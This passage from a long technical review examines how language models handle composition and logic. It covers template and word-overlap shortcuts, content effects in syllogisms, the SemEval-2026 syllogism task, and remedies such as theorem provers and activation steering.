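A flexible enough formula could store "scientist as subject" as a unit unrelated to "scientist as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs of filler and role while fitting the formula, then tested it on sentences that contained them. If the vectors weren't systematic, the formula could match the remaining words to the remaining places only by chance. With three unfamiliar pairs there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. The formula did much better than this for nearly all the networks and tasks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

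GPT-OSS's own training data no doubt included scientists as subjects, so the result shows that its vectors for familiar combinations follow a system, but not that it could handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly vectors only for combinations in its training data. They compare it to an early word-vector method in which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* came out close to *queen*. The method is a lookup table, so if *queen* had been missing from the training text, it would have had no suitable vector. Their suggestion would explain how networks with compositional vectors can still fail tests like those with *jump*, even though An and Du found that more orderly vectors went with better accuracy in small transformers.

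In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the geometry of a model's vectors to help predict its mistakes. Another version of the work, *Lossy Superposition*, reports that models reliably combined two concepts whose vectors were nearly at right angles.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, found vectors and behaviour coming apart. They tested three kinds of inference:

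| Task | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the adjective | a new record is a record | an alleged thief is a thief |
| Keep the adjective with a broader noun | a red car is a red vehicle | a small elephant is a small animal |
| Recognise a kind of thing | a trenchcoat is a coat | a turncoat is a coat |

Dhar and colleagues tested four families of models from 2023 and 2024, each in a basic version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a larger version. On the first task, Llama 2's score fell from 78.0 to 18.0 with instruction training. Qwen2.5-Coder's fell from 77.6 to 20.9, and its larger version scored 12.6. Yet the researchers could identify the right answers from every model's hidden states at above-chance rates, using linear classifiers for the first two tasks and vector similarities for the third. They conclude that the models encode compositional knowledge reliably but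 don't consistently express it.

Part of the gap may have a less interesting explanation, which is that some models gave the same answer to almost every item. On the second task, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model gets on this measure by always giving the same answer, if half the items are valid. On the first task, three models share the top score of 78.49, which constant answers would also produce if about 85% of the items had the same correct answer. These three models may therefore not have been doing the first task at all, and the large drops may mostly reflect a switch from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no".

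The classifiers' success may not be evidence of much compositionality either. A classifier can learn from labelled examples that *alleged* tends to go with invalid inferences, which is a fact about one word. Dhar and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states, and they accept that their results can't show whether the models use the information the classifiers detect.

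## Sentence patterns as shortcuts to answers

A model whose vectors record the structure of a sentence may still rely on a simpler cue to answer, such as the sequence of parts of speech, which is strongly represented in almost every layer of DeepSeek-V3. If a particular sequence appears in the training data mostly in questions about countries, a model may learn to name a country whenever that sequence appears, regardless of what the question means.

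### How a template becomes tied to a subject

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text, whatever words fill it. The phrases *a romantic comedy about a corporate executive* and *a humorous insight into the perceived class* share a template (article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun) but only one word. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) found that 76% of the templates in model-generated text also appeared in the pretraining data, compared with 35% of the templates in human-written text. OLMo, an open language model, had learned its templates by the first checkpoint saved during training.

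A template has no subject matter of its own, but it can still be evidence of a question's topic. For example, if a template appears in 30% of the geography questions in a training set but in only 1% of the whole set, a model can use it to predict that a question is about geography before processing what the words mean.

To test whether models learn such ties, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, took pairs of names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relation (country, capital, occupation, author and so on). They gave each relation its own template to make the tie as close as possible. They then trained OLMo-2 models, which had already learned from ordinary text, on 21,606 of these examples and had them supply the second name.

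The test used five versions of each sentence. These are the ones for the country relation:

| Version | What changes | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | nothing | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | the words | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | the words and the meaning | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
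| Disfluent | the words, leaving no meaning | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | the template | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

Shaib and colleagues also put each pair into templates that belong to other relations. The table shows how often the models gave the original answer, first inside the template's usual area and then outside it:

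| Version | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonym | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonym | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

The smallest model gave the original answer 90% of the time when a sentence kept the template but changed the meaning, and only 53% of the time when it kept the meaning but changed the template. Form seems to override content here, which is the reverse of accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but their performance dropped about as much outside the usual area.

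### Why the pattern points to the template

A right answer to an altered question could have several causes. If the model had simply memorised that Paris goes with France, it would answer "France" in any sentence. Shaib and colleagues therefore compare all the versions, inside and outside the area:

| What the model has learned | Original answer inside the area | Original answer outside it |
|---|---|---|
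| The task | on exact, synonym and paraphrase only | the same |
| The pair of names | on every version | the same |
| The exact prompt | on exact only | not needed to tell |
| Particular words tied to the area | on exact and synonym only | rarely |
| The template tied to the area | even on antonym and disfluent | much less often |

Only the last row combines success despite a changed meaning with failure in a new template. The errors also fit that row. For example, a model answered "river" rather than "France" when Tarn-et-Garonne, a French department, was put in the template for asking what kind of thing something is.

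The controlled models match that row only in part. A disfluent prompt has the same sequence of parts of speech as the exact one, so a model that relied on the sequence alone would do equally well on both. The OLMo-2 versions gave the original answer to only 7% to 28% of disfluent prompts inside the area. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, overstates this result by reporting that models "often" answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense. Small words may be part of the cue, since the antonym prompt in the first table keeps *is*, *to*, *a* and *with* from the exact one, while the disfluent prompt keeps only *to*.

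That antonym prompt also does a poor job of reversing the meaning, since lacking a detachment is more or less the same as having an association. Other prompts reverse it better, such as one that changes *typically pairs with* to *rarely connects to*.

A larger problem is that Shaib and colleagues kept the sentences vague so that no wording would hint at the relation. When they put the United Kingdom into the country template, they expected "London", because the pairing of the United Kingdom with London came from another relation. The model answered "England", which is also a reasonable association. The meaning of the sentence doesn't favour either answer, and in training the template had been the best clue to the kind of answer wanted. The experiment is good evidence that models learn a tie between template and kind of answer when the data contain one, but much weaker evidence that they would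 follow a template against a clear meaning.

### The same check on released models

Shaib and colleagues propose their comparison as a check that developers can run on finished models. It has three steps:

1. Collect templates from the instructions in the training data.
2. Try every problem in every template with the exact wording. Count a template as inside the area for a problem if the model gets it right, and outside if it gets it wrong.
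3. Run the other four versions and compare the results with the profiles above.

They applied it to FlanV2, a collection of instructions that fits many tasks into fixed templates. These are the scores on synonym prompts for two tasks, judging the sentiment of short posts and labelling inference problems:

| Model | Sentiment, inside → outside | Inference, inside → outside |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion weights | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
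| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

In one sentiment problem, the post *Gonna do some art then satisfy my week-long Sims craving* is labeled "positive". The antonym version of the question is *What is not the attitude of this bulletin?*, with the choices positive, negative and neutral. "Negative" and "neutral" would both be right. GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude is positive, which would be correct if the question had no *not*. A person might give the same answer, because the question is so odd that the *not* could seem like a mistake.

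The drops in the table are less informative than those of the controlled models, because the second step sorts templates by whether the model succeeded on them. If the model fails on one prompt, it will tend to fail on another that differs by a few synonyms, whatever the reason for the first failure. Any sensitivity to wording would therefore produce a drop, even if no template were tied to any subject.

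The scores also seem to be based on few cases. GPT-4o-mini's sentiment scores are all multiples of one eighth inside the area and one ninth outside it, so its fall from 100% to 44% may be from eight out of eight to four out of nine. On the inference task, GPT-4o gave the original answer twice as often for antonyms (89%) as for synonyms (44%), which reliance on templates doesn't explain. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, since only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data. They also tested no reasoning models.

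### Judging entailment by shared words

Inference models had shown a similar weakness years earlier, with clearer evidence. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MultiNLI judge entailment by how much of the second sentence appears in the first. They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. In half of them the entailment holds, and in the other half it fails in ways like these:

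| Shortcut | First sentence | What it doesn't entail |
|---|---|---|
| All the words appear | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| They appear next to each other | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| They form a complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, but on the HANS pairs without entailment, it and three other networks mostly scored below 10%. Guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that simply swap the subject and object, such as *The judge called the lawyer* and *The lawyer called the judge*. People recruited online also found HANS difficult, but they were about equally accurate on pairs with entailment (75%) and without it (77%), so they weren't using the same shortcut.

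The shortcut usually works on the training data. In MultiNLI, 2,158 pairs fit the rule that shared words mean entailment, and 261 break it. About half of those exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, so a network could handle them with a second shortcut. BERT probably had the syntactic information needed to avoid the shortcut, since other tests show that it distinguishes subjects from objects. But training on MultiNLI did little to reinforce the use of that information, because models can do fairly well on such data using words alone, as the summing baselines had shown.

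Later models do better, though unevenly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, report these accuracies on HANS pairs without entailment:

| Model | All the words appear | Next to each other | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 was right every time on pairs such as the one about the doctor and the actor, so it could use structure there, but it got a quarter of the pairs in the next column wrong. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS overall. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised that score to 87% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MultiNLI from 91% to 75%. The graphs mainly made it more likely to answer "no", which helps on HANS and hurts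 elsewhere.

Shared words also distort sentence vectors. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sentence's vector is closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Models trained specifically to compare meanings were almost perfect when the difference was a name, but did poorly when it was only an attribute or a relation, such as who acts on whom.

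### Shortcuts alongside correct inference

A model that uses a shortcut may also be able to do without it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested this with eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted all the nouns from inference problems and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

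With three labels, guessing would get a third right, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its accuracy above chance. The seven models that answer without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose problems were written to defeat such shortcuts. The models were the same, so much of their apparent skill at reading sentences without nouns comes from how people wrote MultiNLI.

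The models might instead have memorised MultiNLI. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new problems from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitate MultiNLI's style, and others avoid its best-known cues, such as a *not* in contradictions. These are the shares that the models kept:

| Words left in the problem | MultiNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| All but the nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
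| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Deleting *not*, *no* and the other small words removes the advantage of the MultiNLI style, as expected if those words carry the cues. But with nothing deleted, all eight models labelled 93% to 98% of the cue-free problems correctly. They could therefore draw the inference without the usual shortcut, even though they could also exploit it when it was available. These problems are fairly easy and don't isolate roles or scope, so the scores are better evidence of correct inference in general than of composition.

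### Changing the training data

If the shortcut comes from the training data, different data should weaken it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the MultiNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. Most of the networks then did very well on HANS, but the one with no access to word order still failed where order mattered. When the added pairs included many in which a passive first sentence did not entail the second, and none in which it did, BERT got 0% on passives with entailment. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive first sentence means no entailment.

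*UNMASK* (2026) presents a method that searches for shortcuts automatically so that training can discourage them. The method raised BERT's accuracy on the hardest word-overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. It also raised BERT's overall HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%, which is still far below GPT-4o's.

Shaib and colleagues did not test a remedy for templates tied to subjects. According to Zewe, they want to try training data with a wider variety of templates. The closest test is in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a language model. The model's artificial training data included questions about the ages of dead people, and the answers always gave dates of birth and death. After a single example stating that Pushkin was born in 1799, the model answered "1814" when asked how old Lermontov was. The developers reworded the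 training questions and answers, varied their context and trained again, and the error no longer appeared in the examples they tried. They give only a handful of examples, and the error came from a repeated answer format, so it is not yet known whether the same changes would weaken the link between a template and a subject.

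## Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

The opposite of answering from a template is answering a question about logical form based on what a sentence says. Researchers usually test for this mistake with syllogisms.

A syllogism is an argument with two premises, one conclusion and three terms. Each sentence relates two of the terms using *all*, *no*, *some* or *some … not*. The argument is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever both premises are true, whatever the terms mean. Whether anyone would believe the conclusion is a separate matter, so there are four kinds of argument:

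| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All flowers need water. Roses are flowers. So roses need water. | All things with fins live in the desert. Dolphins have fins. So dolphins live in the desert. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All flowers need water. Dolphins need water. So dolphins are flowers. |

The argument about dolphins in the desert and the invalid argument about roses come from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026). The other two are variations on them. Both invalid arguments have the same form. The invalid one about dolphins has true premises and a false conclusion, so that form can't be valid. The argument about roses is therefore invalid too, even though roses are flowers.

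The content effect is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, or to reject it because its conclusion isn't. It is an old finding about people. In three experiments, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found that both belief and logic strongly affected people's judgements, and that belief mattered more when the argument was invalid. (This is the psychologist Jonathan Evans, whose work has no connection with PossibleWorldNet.)

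In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models, which were more accurate when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge. The effect appeared in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

### How much belief and form each matter

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measures the effect in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Its 1,280 syllogisms use ten sets of three terms, such as *labradors*, *dogs* and *canines*. Half have true conclusions, such as *some dogs are canines*, and half have false ones, such as *some dogs are cats*. The models judged each argument either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

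The table shows how often two of these models accepted each kind of argument as valid. The figures for people come from Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), a popular account of the 1983 study, and probably cover only one of that study's three experiments.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
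| Qwen2.5-32B, immediately | 100% | 61% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after written steps | 99% | 93% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, immediately | 97% | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B, after written steps | 95% | 93% | 1% | 0% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as the average of two gaps, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. For Qwen2.5-32B without written steps, this is

½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (32.5 − 2.0)] ≈ 34.8 points

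Written steps reduced the effect to about ten points. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21 points to less than two.

In the same figures, logical form had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-32B's answers than belief did. Among arguments with unbelievable conclusions, the model accepted 61% of the valid ones and only 2% of the invalid ones, a difference of 59 points. Among those with believable conclusions, the difference was about 67 points. For people, the differences were 38 points with unbelievable conclusions and zero with believable ones. The syllogisms were different, so this doesn't prove that the model is more logical than people, but it does show that a large content effect can coexist with a strong response to logical form. Nor does a content effect alone show a failure to understand logical words, since we wouldn't conclude from the human figures that people don't understand the word *all*.

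The bias also differs between models and people. People mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Qwen3-14B rarely did this, but it rejected about four in ten valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Some of this may come from confusion about what "valid" means, since in everyday conversation an argument with a false premise is a bad argument. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the training data encourage the confusion. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so the data contain few examples that separate validity from truth.

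### Directions for validity and plausibility

To find out how the models represent the two properties, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last position before each answer and computed

validity direction = average state before "valid" − average state before "invalid"

They sorted the states by the model's answers, right or wrong, to find out what the model treats as valid. For the plausibility direction, they asked the model whether single statements taken from the conclusions were true, then subtracted the averages in the same way.

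In the layers where these directions affect the answers most, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models in the table. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two other properties, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another, with cosine similarities from −0.17 to 0.13.

A two-dimensional example shows how an overlap between the validity and plausibility directions could produce a content effect. Suppose the validity direction is (1, 0) and the plausibility direction is (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6, and the model answers "valid" whenever the first number in its state is above zero. For an invalid argument with the state (−0.4, 0), the model correctly answers "invalid". If a believable conclusion adds the plausibility direction, the state becomes (0.2, 0.8) and the answer changes to "valid". If the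 plausibility direction were instead (0, 1), at right angles to the validity direction, the first number would stay at −0.4 and the model would still answer "invalid".

Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 5.6 points larger for each 0.1 increase in the cosine similarity between the two directions (p = 0.017). But having the models write out their steps greatly reduced the content effect without making the two directions any less similar, so the similarity can explain only part of the effect.

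Bertolazzi and colleagues also changed the hidden states to test whether the model uses the directions that can be read from them. They added a direction when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". In late layers, the validity direction reversed nearly every answer. The plausibility direction also reversed a large share of validity judgements in some of those layers, and the validity direction reversed judgements about whether statements were true.

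The two directions interact, but it is less clear what they represent. Each is computed from the model's states just before an answer, grouped by that answer. Both may partly represent a general tendency to give approving answers, since "valid" and "true" express approval, while "broader" and "narrower" don't. If so, changing a late layer may affect how the model expresses its answer more than how it evaluates the argument.

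Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the two properties. For each layer, they subtracted the average state during questions about truth from the average state during questions about validity. Adding 1.5 times this difference at one layer of Qwen2.5-32B reduced the content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many errors, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable.

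### The syllogism circuit

Average states don't show how a model gets from the premises to a conclusion. In 2025, Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas looked for the circuit behind syllogisms, meaning the parts of a model that together carry out the task. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), the circuit works in three stages. It suppresses the middle term, which occurs in both premises but not in the conclusion, and passes on information through attention heads called "mover heads".

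In *all roses are flowers* and *all flowers need water*, the middle term is *flowers*. Suppressing it leaves *roses* and *need water*, the two parts of the conclusion. This operation doesn't depend on what a flower is, but Kim and colleagues found other attention heads that carry beliefs about the world and interfere with the circuit.

This fits the acceptance rates above, in which form has a large effect and belief shifts the result. It is evidence that a model can have an inference mechanism that doesn't depend on content and still give answers that depend on content. The mechanism seems narrower than an understanding of logic, though, because suppressing *flowers* picks out the right terms without determining whether the conclusion should begin with *all*, *some* or *no*.

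### SemEval-2026 Task 11

In early 2026, research teams competed to reduce the content effect in a task at SemEval, the competition series that also produced SICK. The training set has 960 English syllogisms, divided almost equally among the four kinds, and the test set for the basic English task has 191. Other parts of the competition add irrelevant premises or use up to twelve languages.

The wording varies, so a program can't simply look for *all* and *some*. One conclusion reads "every canine falls under the category of mammals". Each system has to say whether the argument is valid, and its content effect is the average of two quantities:

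- the difference in accuracy between believable and unbelievable arguments, with validity held constant
- the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, with believability held constant

The second quantity can be large for reasons unrelated to belief. A program that calls every argument invalid ignores content, yet it gets every invalid argument right and every valid one wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure includes only the first kind of difference.

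The final ranking combines the content effect with accuracy:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A perfect system scores 100. With 98% accuracy and a content effect of 2.3, the score is only about 45.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, showed that chance alone can cause such a drop. The test set has only about 48 arguments of each kind, so even an unbiased system will usually make slightly more errors on some kinds than on others. An unbiased system with 98% accuracy has an expected content effect of about 2.3. They simulated unbiased systems and compared them with the entries in the basic English task. Only four entries had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce, so most differences between the leading scores are weak evidence about bias.

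### Handing the inference to a program

One remedy is to have a language model translate the argument into logic and then use an ordinary program to check whether it is valid. Beliefs about dolphins can't affect this check because the program treats *dolphins* as an arbitrary label.

Kartáč and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights to translate each sentence into a formula separately, so that the model couldn't adjust the translation to suit the whole argument. Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, then searched for a proof. On the official test, the system reached 95.3% accuracy with a content effect of 3.2, and ranked 19th of 35.

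*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) uses a lookup table, which is simpler than a prover. A syllogism can have 256 forms, depending on its quantifiers and the order of its terms, and 24 of them are valid. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each argument in standard wording such as *All A are B*, and a program looks up its form in the table. This method got every argument in the English test right. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also achieved a perfect score with a table of the 24 valid forms.

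These systems leave the inference to a program, but the language model still has to work out the structural meaning of each sentence: which quantifier applies, what a *not* covers, and which term comes first. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that a language model can do this across varied wordings, at least for the four types of sentence that syllogisms use.

Other systems have made mistakes at this step that a prover can't correct. *There are no humans that are not made of glass* means that all humans are made of glass, but a model used by Akinfaderin and Diallo translated it as a sentence with *no*. Kartáč and colleagues' system read *it is not true that any flower is a plant* as "not every flower is a plant", while in the competition's labels it means "no flower is a plant". Both mistakes concern the scope of negation.

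Akinfaderin and Diallo had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument, and used Z3, another theorem prover, only to decide three-to-two votes. In tests on the training set, Z3 overruled the majority 30 times and was right in 19 of those cases. In the other 11, it rejected a valid argument, because a mistranslation is much more likely to break a proof than to create one. Used alone, Z3 had a content effect of 26, although believability accounted for almost none of it. Z3 was right on 50.5% of valid believable arguments and 53.9% of valid unbelievable ones, compared with 98.0% of invalid believable arguments and 97.2% of invalid unbelievable ones.

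### Adjusting the hidden states

Steering is meant to correct the bias by changing the model's hidden states. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average hidden state that led to wrong answers from the average that led to correct ones. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's hidden state at the end of each new argument. This reduced the content effect in most of the eight small models they tested.

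Steering in a fixed direction did not help Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, because either direction reduced errors on valid or invalid arguments while adding errors on the other kind. Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the direction separately for each argument. They compared the argument's hidden state with stored states from training arguments, then steered the model towards "valid" if most of the nearest ones came from valid arguments and towards "invalid" otherwise. Accuracy rose by almost 15 points.

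The nearest stored states are such a good guide that the model's hidden state must have contained information about validity that its answer didn't reflect. This is perhaps the clearest case here of a model that represents logical form but bases its answer on something else. But the training and test arguments follow the same set of forms, so the stored states, like the table of valid forms, may help only with the forms they cover.

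Tests on other kinds of reasoning support this caution. Valentino and colleagues applied fixed steering to three models on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, and on Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model detects when a formally valid inference conflicts with the facts. Accuracy improved in two of the six cases, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest drop was for Gemma 2 on ProntoQA, from 62.2% to 52.2%.

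Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to predict, from the hidden state for *All flowers need water*, the state the model would have for *All X need Y*, then moved the model's states towards the prediction. They scored the results by multiplying accuracy by one minus the gap between arguments in which logic and belief agree and those in which they conflict. In English, the average score of six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100. Although trained only on English, the small networks also raised the average from 47.8 to 85.6 across six other widely used languages. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the average rose only from 52.0 to 68.4, perhaps because the models understand these languages less well.

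The table below compares translation and steering. Each number is the change from the model's own answers. Valentino and colleagues defined the content effect in much the same way as the competition but used different syllogisms, so the two groups of rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Method | Model | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and Prover9 | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 84.2% → 95.8% | 14.7 → 2.3 |
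| Translation and table of forms | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% → 100% | 2.1 → 0 |
| Z3 as tie-breaker | five combinations of model and prompt | 93.4% → 94.3% | 3.4 → 2.9 |
| Fixed steering | Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Fixed steering | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Steering that depends on the argument | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |

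Translation is the safer choice for someone who just wants correct answers about syllogisms, because it works without access to the hidden states and its failures are easy to inspect. Steering shows more about the model, because the answers still come from the network.

Training can also reduce the content effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced real terms with abstract placeholders in some of the training arguments and reached 96.3% accuracy with a content effect of 2.2, slightly better than the Prover9 system's official result. Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026), in *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tried steering, symbolic notation and further training, and got their best result from training a model on written-out reasoning.

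### Models that write out their steps

Models can reduce the bias by writing out their reasoning, without an outside program. A model can restate *all things with fins live in the desert* as *all A are B* and then reason from that version, much as writing down an intermediate result helps with nested arithmetic. In the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, the content effect was significantly smaller when the models wrote out their steps (p < 0.01). The effect nearly disappeared in Qwen3-14B, which its developers had trained to reason at length.

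Weaker models benefit less from written reasoning. Writing out its steps raised the score of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, only from 30.2 to 34.3 on Maraia and colleagues' measure. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's tests, adding written reasoning to the examples in the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's content effect from 3.8 to 10.1. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 in the table above is also a reasoning model, yet it judged only 84.2% of the arguments correctly by itself. Its accuracy fell to 79.2% when Kartáč and colleagues gave it the formulas instead of the English sentences, so it was much better at translating an argument than at judging one.

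Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and larger model, made only a few errors on the 191 test arguments without any help. In two cases, it classified an invalid argument with a believable conclusion as valid. Other errors came from phrases such as *a number of*. Stronger models have appeared since, so short syllogisms probably no longer reveal much about the best systems.

Other kinds of argument may reveal more. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested inferences about what is obligatory, permitted, certain or possible, using sensible, implausible and nonsense content. They again found content effects. Even the best models were often inconsistent about basic inferences, such as these two:

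- *It is obligatory to answer your question*, so *it is permitted to answer your question*.
- *It is not permitted to answer your question*, so *it is not obligatory to answer your question*.

Each inference in this pair follows from the other by the ordinary logic of *not*, so anyone who accepts one should accept both. Their content is equally believable, so a model that accepts only one has a problem with structure that belief can't explain. In the syllogisms that Ozeki and colleagues tested, negation affected difficulty more than validity did.
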